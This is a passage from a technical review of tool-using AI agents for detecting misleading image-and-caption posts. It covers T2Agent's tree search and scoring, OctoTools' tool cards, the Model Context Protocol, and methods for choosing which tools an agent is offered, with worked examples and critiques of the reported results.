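|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.53 | 0.64 |
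| Picture | 0 | 0.1 | Infinite | 1.77 | 0.52 |
| Match | 0 | 0.2 | Infinite | 1.87 | 0.62 |

Standard UCT leaves the two unvisited branches tied, so the program needs another way to choose between them. The modified formula ranks them by the model's weights. With C = 0.5, it also makes the search return to the caption before trying either of the other two branches. The search still tries every unvisited branch eventually, because the branch's score rises with each visit to its parent. At C = 2, the second term of that score alone grows from 1.67 after one visit to the parent to 2.68 after five.

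With the reported setting of C = 2, however, the change has little effect on the second attempt. An unvisited branch with a weight of only 0.02 scores 1.69, slightly more than the 1.68 for a visited branch with a perfect value of 1. The search would therefore almost always try an unvisited branch, as it would under standard UCT.

The published examples don't follow this pattern. In the Nefertiti example, the second attempt returns to the caption branch, which the formula would score at 1.25, even though both unvisited branches would score at least 1.67. The run on the Romney post, in the longer version of *T2Agent*, also returns to the match branch without trying the picture branch. The pseudocode in that version uses V(s) instead of V(s)/(N(s) + 1), but this would not change either choice. The system as run probably used a smaller C or a somewhat different rule, so a developer who wants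 to reproduce it should work from the released code.

The initial weights made little difference. When the developers replaced them with random ones in a test with GPT-4.1-nano, accuracy fell from 56.9% to 56.0% and the average number of attempts rose from 2.28 to 2.40.

### From branch scores to one verdict

If one branch finds a falsehood with high confidence, the search stops and that branch gives the label. Otherwise, code combines the branches. It first turns each confidence score into a probability that the source is fake. If the branch answered "fake", this is the confidence score Sᶜ, and if the branch answered "real", it is 1 − Sᶜ. The probability that the whole post is real is then the geometric mean of the probabilities that each source is real:

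p(real) = [ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ]^(1/n).

The final label is whichever is largest among p(real) and the separate fake probabilities.

If the probability of "fake" is 0.2 for the caption, 0.1 for the picture and 0.7 for the match, then p(real) is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.216, which is 0.6. Since 0.7 is larger than 0.6, the system labels the post a mismatch. If the match branch had answered "fake" with a confidence of 0.6, p(real) would have been 0.66 and the system would have labeled the post real.

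*T2Agent* justifies the formula by assuming that the sources give independent evidence. But if they did, the probability that all three are real would be the product, 0.216, without the cube root. The formula's 0.6 can't be the probability that the post is real under any assumption, because a real post needs all three sources to be real, and the third has only a 0.3 probability of being real. The geometric mean is better understood as an average score, which keeps posts with two and three checked sources on the same scale. Using it makes the system call fewer posts fake than the probabilities alone would justify.

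The independence assumption is doubtful as well. The same model reasons in every branch and also answers the questions about the picture, so one misreading can affect several branches. This happened with a post whose caption describes the tennis player Andy Murray returning a ball to Yen-Hsun Lu. The picture shows someone holding a trophy, so the correct label is mismatch. In the match branch, the model generated a question about whether the person was a tennis player celebrating a victory. The answer was that this was likely, and the branch output "match". In the picture branch, the model again interpreted the picture as a victory celebration and found nothing wrong. The two branches agreed, but both relied on the same description of the picture, and the system labeled the post real.

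Fake pictures and false captions also tend to occur together. Someone who invents a story about Carlos Santana being president may well generate a picture to go with it. MMFakeBench gives each post only one label, so in that benchmark a fake picture makes a false caption less likely.

Stopping at the first confident falsehood can cause real posts to be labeled as false. Suppose each branch independently reports a confident falsehood on 10% of real posts. With all three branches checked, about 27% of real posts would be labeled as false. The stopping rule also brings back some of MMD-Agent's lock-in, since a confident mistake in one branch prevents the others from correcting it. Unlike MMD-Agent, however, T2Agent can leave a doubtful branch open and return to it.

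### Results on MMFakeBench

T2Agent did better than MMD-Agent with all three backbone models that its developers tried, as *T2Agent* reports.

| Backbone model | Accuracy, MMD-Agent | Accuracy, T2Agent | Relative gain | Macro-F1, MMD-Agent | Macro-F1, T2Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.4% | 56.9% | 34% | 39.8 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5% | 62.9% | 30% | 47.8 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 75.3% | 22% | 61.4 | 75.9 |

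Accuracy with GPT-4o rises by about 22% in relative terms. The paper's introduction gives 28.7%, but that is the average relative gain over the three models. The gain is about 14 percentage points with each model.

An ablation with GPT-4.1-nano, in which the developers added the parts separately, shows where the gain comes from.

| Version | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-Agent | 42.4% | 39.8 |
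| Added tools only | 45.9% | 41.3 |
| Search only | 53.4% | 53.5 |
| Search and added tools | 56.9% | 56.8 |

Tree search accounts for 11 of the 14.5 points. The added tools, Google search and a service that recognizes objects and people in pictures, contribute 3.5 points with or without tree search. Better tools therefore do not fully explain T2Agent's advantage over MMD-Agent.

But "search" covers several changes. T2Agent delays its verdict, makes more model calls, scores its own attempts and combines the branches by a new rule. The ablation doesn't include a version that runs all three branches in a fixed order and then applies the same decision rule. Such a version might do nearly as well, because random starting weights lowered accuracy by less than one point.

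The comparison with LRQ-FACT, the fixed workflow that collects all its evidence before one final verdict, supports the same conclusion. With GPT-4o, LRQ-FACT's accuracy was 9.2 points above MMD-Agent's and 4.5 below T2Agent's. This suggests that a better fixed workflow can achieve about two thirds of T2Agent's improvement over MMD-Agent, a weaker conclusion than the claim in *T2Agent* that its lead proves dynamic verification is necessary. The LRQ-FACT score comes from LRQ-FACT's own developers, so differences in prompts or search results could account for part of the remaining gap.

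### A harder test on AMG

MMFakeBench includes many falsehoods that researchers constructed. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Each Fake News is Fake in its Own Way*, collected AMG's false posts from Instagram, Twitter and Facebook, using fact-checkers' articles to find them. Trained annotators then sorted the false posts into five kinds:

- Image fabrication: someone altered or generated the picture.
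- Non-evidential image: the picture contains only text, which proves nothing.
- Entity inconsistency: the people or things in the caption aren't the ones in the picture.
- Event inconsistency: the right people or things appear, but the caption misrepresents what happened.
- Time inconsistency: the picture is real but old, like the flood photograph passed off as Lisbon this morning.

T2Agent's lead over MMD-Agent is even larger on AMG. With GPT-4o, T2Agent reached 57.9% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 51.0, compared with 30.6% and 36.5 for MMD-Agent. With each of the two smaller models, T2Agent's accuracy was 31 points higher. But for AMG, T2Agent's toolkit includes a reverse image search that dates pictures and a detector of altered images, and MMD-Agent has neither. Without an ablation on AMG, the effect of T2Agent's tree search can't be separated from the effect of these tools.

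Trained classifiers are a tougher comparison. Guo and colleagues trained five on AMG, including their own, MGCA. The T2Agent results in the table come from the paper *T2Agent*.

| System | Trained on AMG | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGCA | Yes | 73.9% | 56.7 |
| CLIP | Yes | 64.7% | 53.3 |
| BMR | Yes | 66.9% | 51.9 |
| T2Agent with GPT-4o | No | 57.9% | 51.0 |
| CAFE | Yes | 63.8% | 46.7 |
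| MCAN | Yes | 61.2% | 46.1 |
| Always answering "real" | No | 59.1% | 12.4 |

All these scores are for choosing among six labels, "real" and the five kinds of falsehood. *T2Agent* compares its accuracy of 57.9% with the 73.9% that Guo and colleagues report for MGCA on the six-label task. MGCA reached 83.2% on the easier task of telling real from fake.

T2Agent's accuracy is therefore slightly below that of a program that calls everything real, whereas every trained classifier is more accurate than that program. T2Agent is still clearly doing something useful, because the program would never find a falsehood and its macro-F1 would be only 12.4.

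*T2Agent* calls the system competitive with trained methods and notes that it has a higher macro-F1 than CAFE and MCAN. Its table leaves out CLIP and BMR, both of which score higher than T2Agent. So T2Agent comes close to the middle of the trained group on macro-F1 without any training examples. This would be valuable for detecting a new kind of falsehood with no labeled data. If a developer has a few thousand labeled posts, a classifier trained on them is likely to be more accurate on similar posts and should cost much less to run.

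### The model as its own judge

T2Agent uses the model's scores to choose branches, close them, end the search and decide the final label. A scoring mistake can therefore lead to a wrong decision at each of these steps.

The prompts in *T2Agent* ask the model for two whole numbers from 1 to 10, one rating how correct the steps so far are and the other rating whether the answer follows from the thoughts and observations. An answer can follow from a wrong observation. In the Murray run, the wrong answer "match" got a reward of 0.6, and the branches that found the caption and picture acceptable got 0.8 each. The scoring worked well in the Romney run, where a low score for the poorly supported first answer kept the search going. Two examples can't show how often the scores are right. Researchers would need to check whether answers scored 0.8 are right more often than answers scored 0.6, and by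 how much.

Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *Fact or Fake?*, adapted the search to depend less on the model's opinion of itself. Half of their trajectory score comes from the model, and code calculates the other half from three properties of the path:

- Progress, which rises with the number of steps L as 1/(1 + e^−(L−2)).
- Tool diversity, the number of different tools divided by the number of steps.
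- Non-redundancy, one minus the share of steps that repeat the tool used just before.

For a path that calls Google twice and then Wikipedia, these come to 0.73, 0.67 and 0.50, and average 0.63. If the model rates the path's coherence at 0.8, the trajectory score is about 0.72.

The calculated half of the score is harder to inflate with confident reasoning, but it measures activity more than usefulness. A second Google search with better terms lowers the score, even though the case may need it. A longer path scores higher on progress even if it finds nothing. A model still produces the confidence score, which matters most for the verdict.

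Sagar and colleagues also replaced the final formula with a debate, in which one model argues for the claim, another argues against it and a third gives the verdict. They report an F1 of about 0.81 on MMFakeBench. Their system judges whether a claim is true, so this figure probably isn't comparable with T2Agent's four-label score of 75.9. Adding the outputs of deepfake detectors as evidence lowered F1 by 0.04 to 0.08, because a picture can be authentic while the claim about it is false, and the model can then draw the wrong conclusion from the detector's output.

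### What the search costs

Tree search multiplies the number of model calls. *T2Agent* reports that its system cost 4.8 times as much as MMD-Agent with GPT-4o, 9 times with GPT-4o-mini and 8 times with GPT-4.1-nano. If the reported cost totals cover the 1,000 posts the developers scored, T2Agent with GPT-4o cost $1.64 per post. DEFAME cost about $0.13 per claim with the same model on a different benchmark.

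T2Agent's developers respond that search lets a cheaper model replace an expensive one. T2Agent with GPT-4o-mini scored 62.9% for $129, while MMD-Agent with GPT-4o scored 61.6% for $344. The accuracies are about equal, so choosing T2Agent over MMD-Agent here saves money, but the saving depends on the price gap between the two models, and model prices change often.

A fairer test would give the fixed pipeline the same budget. For the price of one T2Agent run with GPT-4.1-nano, a developer could run MMD-Agent eight times on the same post and take the most common answer. Voting would reduce the errors that vary from run to run, though it wouldn't correct mistakes MMD-Agent makes every time or give it a new tool. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether some of the 11 points attributed to search in the ablation come from spending more on each post.

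## Toolkits that accept new tools without redesign

T2Agent could date pictures on the AMG benchmark because its developers gave it a reverse image search. The work needed to add such a tool depends on the system's design. In MMD-Agent, a developer would have to write a new step, choose its place in the order and connect its result to the later checks. In a plug-and-play toolkit, the developer writes the tool and its description, and the rest of the system stays the same.

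Adding tools without redesign requires a common calling interface, so that the same code can run any tool. Every tool also needs a description that the planner, the part of the system that picks the next step, can read. The planner's code must not name particular tools, so that it works with whatever tools are available. MMD-Agent doesn't meet this last condition because its developers built Wikipedia into the caption check. T2Agent meets it only partly, since its developers assigned tools to branches and prompted the model to try Wikipedia before Google.

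### A tool card, field by field

*OctoTools* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that meets all these conditions. Each tool has a tool card, a standard description of its purpose, inputs, outputs and limits. The table summarizes the card for a tool that classifies microscope images of tissue.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Path_Generalist_Classifier_Tool |
| Description | Answers multiple-choice questions about tissue images stained with H&E, a standard pair of dyes. Not for open-ended questions or other images |
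| Inputs | The path to the image file, and a list of options |
| Output | Text giving the classification |
| Example calls | One call asks the tool to choose between two types of lung cancer |
| Limitations | Unsuitable for ordinary photographs, X-rays and CT or MRI scans. Not always reliable, so other tools or the model's own knowledge should confirm the result |
| Best practice | Give clear and specific options |

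The limitations and best practice are the developer's advice, and some cards, such as the one for Google search, leave them out. For the reverse image search in the Lisbon example, the most useful line might be the limitation that finding no earlier copy doesn't prove the picture is new.

A developer can also replace a tool without changing the planner. For example, Lu and colleagues upgraded an object detector to a newer model.

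### How OctoTools answers a question

OctoTools works in six stages. All of them except the fourth are calls to the backbone model.

1. The query analyzer reads the question and all the tool cards. It lists the skills and tools that the question seems to need.
2. The action predictor picks one tool and writes a sub-goal for it, such as "detect baseballs in the image". It also lists the file names and earlier results that the tool will need.
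3. The command generator reads the chosen tool's card and turns the sub-goal into a short Python program. Every program runs its tool through the same function, `tool.execute()`, with the inputs named on the card.
4. The command executor runs the program and adds the result, or the error message, to the record.
5. The context verifier checks whether the record answers the question. Its prompt asks about contradictions, unused tools that might help, and results that need confirming because of a tool's limitations. If the answer is incomplete, code returns to stage 2.
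6. The solution summarizer writes the final answer from the record.

The prompts for the first two stages and the verifier contain blanks that code fills with the names and cards of the available tools, so a new tool becomes available to the planner as soon as its card is in the toolkit. As in DEFAME, the developers fixed the order of the stages, while the model's output determines which tools run and when the loop ends. In the main experiments, the loop could run for at most ten steps or 300 seconds.

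### What OctoTools gained

Lu and colleagues tested OctoTools on 16 benchmarks in 2025, using an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They used up to 200 test questions per benchmark and averaged three runs. The middle column of the table shows results for a version with no specialized tools, which could only call GPT-4o on one subtask after another.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, direct | OctoTools, GPT-4o as only tool | OctoTools |
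|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzles) | 22.2% | 37.8% | 44.7% |
| PathCLS (tissue images) | 36.0% | 37.0% | 58.2% |
| GAIA-Text (multi-step questions for agents) | 8.7% | 9.7% | 18.4% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 84.5% | 92.8% | 91.5% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.7% | 53.7% | 54.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 49.2% | 53.4% | 58.5% |

OctoTools gained 9.3 points over direct prompting and 7.7 over chain-of-thought prompting. Of the 9.3 points, 4.2 came from working in steps and 5.1 from the specialized tools. The split varies a lot between tasks. Almost all of the gain on PathCLS came from tools, mainly the tissue classifier, while all of the gain on MedQA came from working in steps.

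The same paper compares OctoTools with three other ways of running an agent, using the same model, tools and limits. OctoTools averaged 58.5%, compared with 51.2% for the open-source framework LangChain, 51.0% for OpenAI's function calling and 47.9% for Microsoft's AutoGen. AutoGen did worse than GPT-4o with no tools at all. The other systems may have scored lower than OctoTools partly because they rarely used the specialized tools, which made up only 11% to 23% of their tool calls, compared with 68% in OctoTools.

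On PathCLS, however, the other three systems scored between 56.3% and 58.2%, about the same as OctoTools. Once a system called the right classifier, the planner made little difference. The planner mattered much more on GAIA-Text, where the best of those three scored 7.9%.

The comparison may somewhat favor OctoTools, because its developers ran the tests and picked the tools for each benchmark by how much they helped OctoTools on validation questions. The scores are also too old to show what current models can do, but the gain held across four other models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ranged from 5.8 to 8.4 points.

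OctoTools doesn't train its planner, so a new tool needs no retraining. A trained planner might work well only with the tools it was trained with. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Small Agent Can Also Rock! Empowering Small Language Models as Hallucination Detector* with HaluAgent, which looks for errors in text written by language models. They trained two small models on about 2,000 trajectories, then added a translator and a calendar, giving the models only instructions and two examples. The models used the translator in over 95% of translation cases and the calendar in all cases involving dates. This was an easy test, because each case clearly required one of the new tools.

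A new kind of task is harder to add than a new tool. Li and colleagues trained MM-VeriAgent to choose tools for checking posts, and they expect that covering a new kind of falsehood would require testing tools again and retraining the model.

### A common standard for connecting tools

An OctoTools card works only in OctoTools. If every application had its own format, connecting 5 applications to 20 tools could take 100 separate connectors. With a common standard, each application and each tool needs only one implementation of the standard, or 25 in total.

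The main standard of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a documented way for an application to list the operations offered by a remote system (an MCP server), call one and receive a structured answer. In the Lisbon example, the model would write its call to the reverse image search as usual. MCP adds two requests from the application to the server. `tools/list` returns the available tools with their descriptions, and `tools/call` sends a tool's name and arguments and returns the result.

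Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports 5 billion downloads of MCP's software kits. Monthly downloads rose from about 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly, but actual use has also grown quickly. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January.

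The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from July 28, 2026. In earlier versions, the application and the server first opened a session, which the server had to track. According to the project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries all the information needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer. If a tool needs to keep information between calls, it can return an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument next time. Servers also send their tool lists in a consistent order and specify how long an application may keep a copy.

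MCP standardizes the interface for calling tools and the format of their descriptions. Each application still needs its own planner, and a server can follow the protocol and still offer a tool that gives wrong answers.

### Testing a tool before adding it

Lu and colleagues examined 200 of OctoTools' failures and found that weak or incapable tools contributed to 65% of them. Poor planning was also common. Only 1.5% of the failures involved an invalid command, so connecting the tools was a much smaller problem than their quality.

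Li and colleagues therefore admitted a tool to MM-VeriAgent's toolkit only if it did better on its subtask than GPT-5-mini working alone. For each subtask they used 300 real posts and 300 with the relevant kind of falsehood, so guessing would score about 50%. They tested a tool alone if it could give a verdict, and attached it to GPT-5-mini if it only supplied evidence, as a web search does.

| Subtask | GPT-5-mini alone | Kept | Dropped |
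|---|---|---|---|
| Is the caption true? | 63% | Google search 75%, Wikipedia search 71%, name extractor 71%, Qwen3-30B as fact-checker 69% | Older fake-news detector 35% |
| Is the picture authentic? | 66% | DFFreq 94%, DDA 91%, MVSS-Net 86%, Qwen3-30B describing manipulation 80% | UnivFD 31% |
| Do they match? | 53% | Image captioner 92% | HAMMER 49%, FKA-Owl 44% |

Nine of the 13 candidates passed. DFFreq passed but the older UnivFD did not, although both detect AI-generated images and a planner reading their descriptions would have little reason to prefer one over the other.

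UnivFD's score of 31% is strangely low for a detector, well below chance. Reversing its answers would give 69%, enough to pass the test. The low score could come from a badly set threshold, swapped labels or test pictures very different from its training pictures. Li and colleagues were right not to use it as it was, but a developer who gets such a score should look for the cause before discarding the tool.

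The test is simple and worth copying, but it can reject a useful tool. A detector that is right 60% of the time would fail, even if it caught the pictures that the model misses. Testing each detector together with the model would identify such tools. Tools that pass may also work poorly together. GPT-5-mini did worse with all nine than with MMD-Agent's smaller toolkit.

The result also depends on the model used for comparison. MM-VeriAgent runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-5-mini, so a tool that failed the test might still have helped the agent. With a stronger model, some of the nine tools might no longer be worth calling. A developer should repeat the test after changing the backbone model.

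### Tools that the agent writes itself

Sometimes the toolkit has no suitable tool. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, a paper from January, let the agent write the missing tool while it works on the problem. Their method, Test-Time Tool Evolution, is for scientific calculations and can start with an empty toolkit. It has five parts:

1. Decomposition: the model splits the problem into operations, such as converting a unit or applying a formula.
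2. Retrieval: for each operation, code looks for an existing tool with a similar description. It measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the best match reaches a threshold, the system reuses that tool.
3. Synthesis: if nothing is similar enough, the model writes a new Python function and the system checks it.
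4. Refinement: the model splits the function into smaller ones that later problems can reuse. Code adds these to the toolkit unless they closely resemble existing tools.
5. Execution: the system runs the chosen tools in order and produces the answer.

The main tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Method | SciBench | SciEval | SciEvo |
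|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no tools | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| Model writes one program per problem | 31% | 21% | 36% |
| Best earlier tool-based method | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Test-Time Tool Evolution | 45% | 30% | 62% |

The SciEvo result deserves less weight, because the researchers built that benchmark with their own method and took many of its questions from SciBench and SciEval. On those two benchmarks, the method beat the best earlier one by 8 and 6 points, respectively. It also beat writing one program per problem by 14 and 9 points, which suggests that splitting the problem and reusing checked functions helps. The advantage could be smaller with a current model, which writes much better code.

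Several safeguards limit the damage from faulty tools. The system adds a new function to the toolkit only if it has valid syntax, runs without errors and passes a check against the rules of its scientific field. If the function fails, the system can reason without it. All code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with a time limit.

These checks can't guarantee a correct result. If the model writes a function for the cross-sectional area of a wire and uses the diameter instead of the radius, the function runs without errors and returns a plausible number that is four times too large. When the researchers built SciEvo, they kept only functions that had led to known correct answers, but an agent working on a new problem has no answer to compare with. Once a faulty function is in the toolkit, the agent can reuse it on later problems. The system removes rarely used tools when the toolkit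 exceeds 500 tools, but it would keep a faulty one that is used often.

The method also suits some tools better than others. A model can write a function that reads the date stored in a photo file, but not one that does a reverse image search, because that depends on a huge index of pictures.

### Vague, overlapping and changing tools

In an open toolkit, different people write the tools and descriptions at different times, perhaps without anyone checking how they fit together. In one small example from OctoTools, the card for the PubMed search tool, which finds medical papers, includes an instruction to use it only if the "more specific ontology tools" are unavailable. None of the 11 tools in the experiments is an ontology tool. The instruction may be left over from another version of the toolkit, and a model has to infer what it means.

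*NaviAgent* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with a standard like MCP, tools name their parameters inconsistently and don't document which tools depend on others. One tool might return a "city_id" that another expects under the name "location_code". Each tool's description could be clear by itself and still not show that the first tool's output can serve as the second's input.

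Another problem is that tools can overlap. OctoTools has an image captioner and a general problem solver, but both are the same backbone model with different prompts. Given a picture of baseballs in buckets, they produced almost the same description. A planner that calls both wastes a step and may treat their agreement as confirmation, even though the same misreading could affect both.

Automatically removing near-duplicates risks discarding useful tools. Test-Time Tool Evolution rejects a new function if its similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.8. Such a check might reject a function that converts Kelvin to Celsius because it closely resembles one that converts Celsius to Kelvin, even though an agent may need both.

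Tools can also change after deployment. MCP made breaking changes in July 2026, although the project promises to keep deprecated features working for at least twelve months. GitHub (2026), which runs a widely used server, noted that the main software kits remained compatible with the older version. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists messaging, transport and agent identity among the priorities for further work. The project's promise covers only the protocol, so the owner of a server can still rename an argument or withdraw a tool at any time. An application that keeps an old copy of the tool list may then go on sending calls in the old form.

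If a call fails with an error message, the agent can at least respond to it. *OctoTools* reports a test with Qwen2.5-7B as the backbone model in which tool calls failed at random. Average accuracy on ten tasks started at 41.4% and fell by 2.0 points when 10% of calls failed, by 1.6 when 40% failed and by 6.1 when 60% failed. The tools had added little accuracy for this model, so even small drops can erase much of their benefit. On MedQA, OctoTools raised the model's score from 66% to 76%, but with only 10% of calls failing, the score dropped to 67%, losing nearly all of that gain.

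NaviAgent tries to work around failed tools. It keeps a graph of tools and their parameters, in which each link has a weight based on how often that sequence of calls has succeeded. The update combines the old weight with the recent success rate:

new weight = η × old weight + (1 − η) × recent success rate,

where η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. If a tool stops working, its links lose weight and the system looks for another route. It can substitute a tool with the same inputs and outputs, go back a step and get the missing information another way, or search for a new set of tools. If the reverse image search went down during the Lisbon check, the first option would be another search service that also accepts a picture and returns earlier copies.

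Jiang and colleagues tested NaviAgent on 303 requests to 50 live services, such as weather and hotel data. With the open model DeepSeek-V3, it completed 64.6% correctly, compared with 52.6% for the best alternative and 34.1% for ReAct. These figures are for the whole system. In a separate test on simulated tools, replacing a fixed graph with one that learns from past calls added 1.7 to 3.1 points, depending on the model.

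Changes to a tool are hardest to notice when they cause no error. Suppose an update makes an image detector return the probability that a picture is authentic instead of the probability that it is synthetic. Every call still succeeds, but the agent misreads each result. Lu, Chen and colleagues recommend saving exact versions of tools so that others can reproduce results, which would also prevent such unnoticed changes. A developer can't save a version of a service that someone else runs, but can regularly send it a few pictures of known origin and check whether the answers have changed.

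## Choosing which tools the model is offered

Toolkits tend to grow when adding a tool takes little more than writing a description, but a larger toolkit can make a model less accurate. Li and colleagues observed this on MMFakeBench with two models that had not been trained on the tools. They tested each model with direct prompting, in MMD-Agent, and in an agent loop with the nine tools that had passed their admission test. The table shows each model's accuracy in the three setups.

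| Model | Setup | Four labels | Real or fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direct prompting | 34.3% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMD-Agent | 41.3% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Nine tools | 26.0% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Direct prompting | 53.4% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | MMD-Agent | 65.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Nine tools | 57.1% | 85.7% |

On the four-label task, the small model did worse with nine tools than with none. The tools helped GPT-5-mini a little, but less than MMD-Agent did. Li and colleagues conclude that having more actions to choose from overwhelms an untrained model.

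MMD-Agent also runs its checks in a fixed order that matches the way the benchmark assigns labels, while the nine-tool version lets the model choose. Some of the drop may come from losing that order. The comparison doesn't include a fixed workflow with all nine tools or an agent loop with only Wikipedia, either of which would separate this effect from that of toolkit size.

GPT-5-mini distinguished real posts from fake ones most accurately when it had all nine tools, so the tools did supply useful evidence. With them, it correctly classified 857 of the 1,000 test posts as real or fake but gave only 571 the right label, so it must have recognized about 286 posts as fake but named the wrong kind of falsehood. With MMD-Agent, the number of such errors was about 169.

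The benchmark's labels may explain this. The larger toolkit has several good image detectors, which MMD-Agent lacks. If one of them correctly flags the picture in the Santana post as synthetic, the model may well answer "image distortion" when the label is "text distortion".

The small model had a different problem, apparently labeling most real posts as fake. Its real-or-fake accuracy was 70.6%, about the same as always answering "fake". Its reported F1 on the same question was 81.0, and if that is the score for fake posts, the model recognized only about 80 of the 300 real ones. Having several image tools makes such false alarms more likely. If the four image tools were as accurate on real pictures as they were overall in the admission test, and their errors were independent, 41% of real pictures would be wrongly flagged by at least one tool.

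More tools can also help. Lu and colleagues ran OctoTools with GPT-4o on 100 questions from each of 16 benchmarks. Average accuracy was 53.9% with only the base tool, in which GPT-4o answers subtasks directly, and 57.4% with the full toolkit. Choosing a subset of tools for each benchmark raised it to 58.9%, a smaller gain than the one from adding the tools.

### One subset for a whole task

The simplest method is to choose the tools once, before the system runs. The developer tries different subsets of the toolkit on examples with known answers and keeps the one that scores best. This fixes which tools the model can see, but the model still decides which of them to call at each step.

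Testing every subset of tools quickly becomes too expensive. Ten optional tools have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and testing each on 100 questions would take 102,400 runs. OctoTools costs about five cents per question with GPT-4o, so the search would cost about $5,000.

Lu and colleagues use a shortcut. They first measure accuracy with the base tools, then add each optional tool d to the base by itself and measure the change:

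Δ(d) = accuracy(base + d) − accuracy(base).

The final toolkit is the base plus every tool for which Δ(d) is above zero. Choosing among ten optional tools takes only 11 tests, or about $55 at the same price. Lu and colleagues call this a greedy search, but it's simpler than the usual kind, which keeps the best tool and then tests the others alongside it. Their version never tests two optional tools together before choosing the final set.

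*T2Agent* uses Bayesian optimization, which can test combinations but tries to test only the promising ones:

1. Code scores the base toolkit on 100 posts.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far. This is a statistical model that gives a predicted accuracy and an uncertainty for every subset, including those not yet tested. The predictions rely most on similar subsets. One way to measure similarity is to count the tools that are in one subset but not the other.
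3. Code calculates the expected improvement of each untested subset and picks the highest.
4. It scores that subset on the 100 posts, adds the result to the data and fits the Gaussian process again.
5. After a set number of rounds, it returns the best subset it has tested.

Let f(S) be the accuracy of subset S, and let S⁺ be the best subset so far. When the goal is to maximize accuracy, the expected improvement is

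EI(S) = E[ max( f(S) − f(S⁺), 0 ) ].

A subset gets credit for the amount by which it might beat the current best, and no penalty for the amount by which it might fall short. If the Gaussian process predicts accuracy μ with standard deviation σ, this becomes

EI(S) = (μ − f(S⁺)) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f(S⁺)) / σ.

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The expected improvement rises with both the predicted accuracy and the uncertainty, so the search sometimes tries a subset whose accuracy is hard to predict.

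The formula in *T2Agent* has the opposite sign, f(S⁺) − f(S). The paper defines f as performance, and its pseudocode returns the subset with the highest f, so a reimplementation needs the sign reversed. The printed formula would be correct if f were an error rate.

### A small example with four tools

Suppose a developer has a basic fact-checking agent and four optional tools: a web search, a reverse image search, a page reader and an old image detector. The hypothetical results below show the agent's performance on 100 scored posts.

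| Toolkit | Correct | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 | |
| Base + web search | 56 | +6 |
| Base + reverse image search | 54 | +4 |
| Base + page reader | 50 | 0 |
| Base + old image detector | 51 | +1 |

OctoTools' rule keeps the two searches and the detector. It drops the page reader, which did nothing by itself because the agent had no way to find pages to open. With the two searches, the page reader could open the articles they find, as it did in the Lisbon example. Suppose the searches and the page reader together would score 64, and the set the rule chose would score 58. The rule would still choose the lower-scoring set because it doesn't test the searches and the page reader together.

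Bayesian optimization could continue from the same five results, the best of which scored 56. The next table shows plausible predictions for three of the untested subsets, with the expected improvement calculated from both the correct formula and the one printed in *T2Agent*.

| Tools added to the base | Predicted score | Standard deviation | EI, correct sign | EI, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
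| Both searches | 57 | 2 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Both searches and page reader | 55 | 6 | 1.93 | 2.93 |
| Page reader and old detector | 50 | 3 | 0.03 | 6.03 |

The correct formula picks the two searches with the page reader. This set has a lower predicted score than the two searches alone, but the prediction is much less certain, so the set has a better chance of a large gain. The code tests it, gets 64 and continues from there. The printed formula would pick the page reader and the old detector, a pair with almost no chance of beating 56.

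With only four tools, the developer could test all 16 subsets. Bayesian optimization becomes worthwhile when there are too many subsets to test them all and the tools depend on one another.

On MMFakeBench, this method chose T2Agent's two added tools, Google search and the recognition service. *T2Agent* doesn't compare this subset with the full toolkit or with one chosen by a simpler method, so it's unclear how much the Bayesian search contributed.

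### How a fixed subset can be wrong

A hundred examples is a small sample for either method. Suppose a useless tool changes ten of the 100 answers, and each change is as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one. There is a 38% chance that the tool will appear to help, in which case OctoTools' rule will keep it. Repeating the test on the same 100 questions reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from having so few questions.

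Choosing a subset of tools on a small sample also makes the subset look better than it is. Lu and colleagues measured the 1.5-point advantage over the full toolkit on the same questions used to choose the subsets, so the true advantage is probably smaller. On separate test questions, the chosen subsets beat the base tool by 5.1 points, about as much as on the original questions, but Lu and colleagues don't report the full toolkit's score on the test questions.

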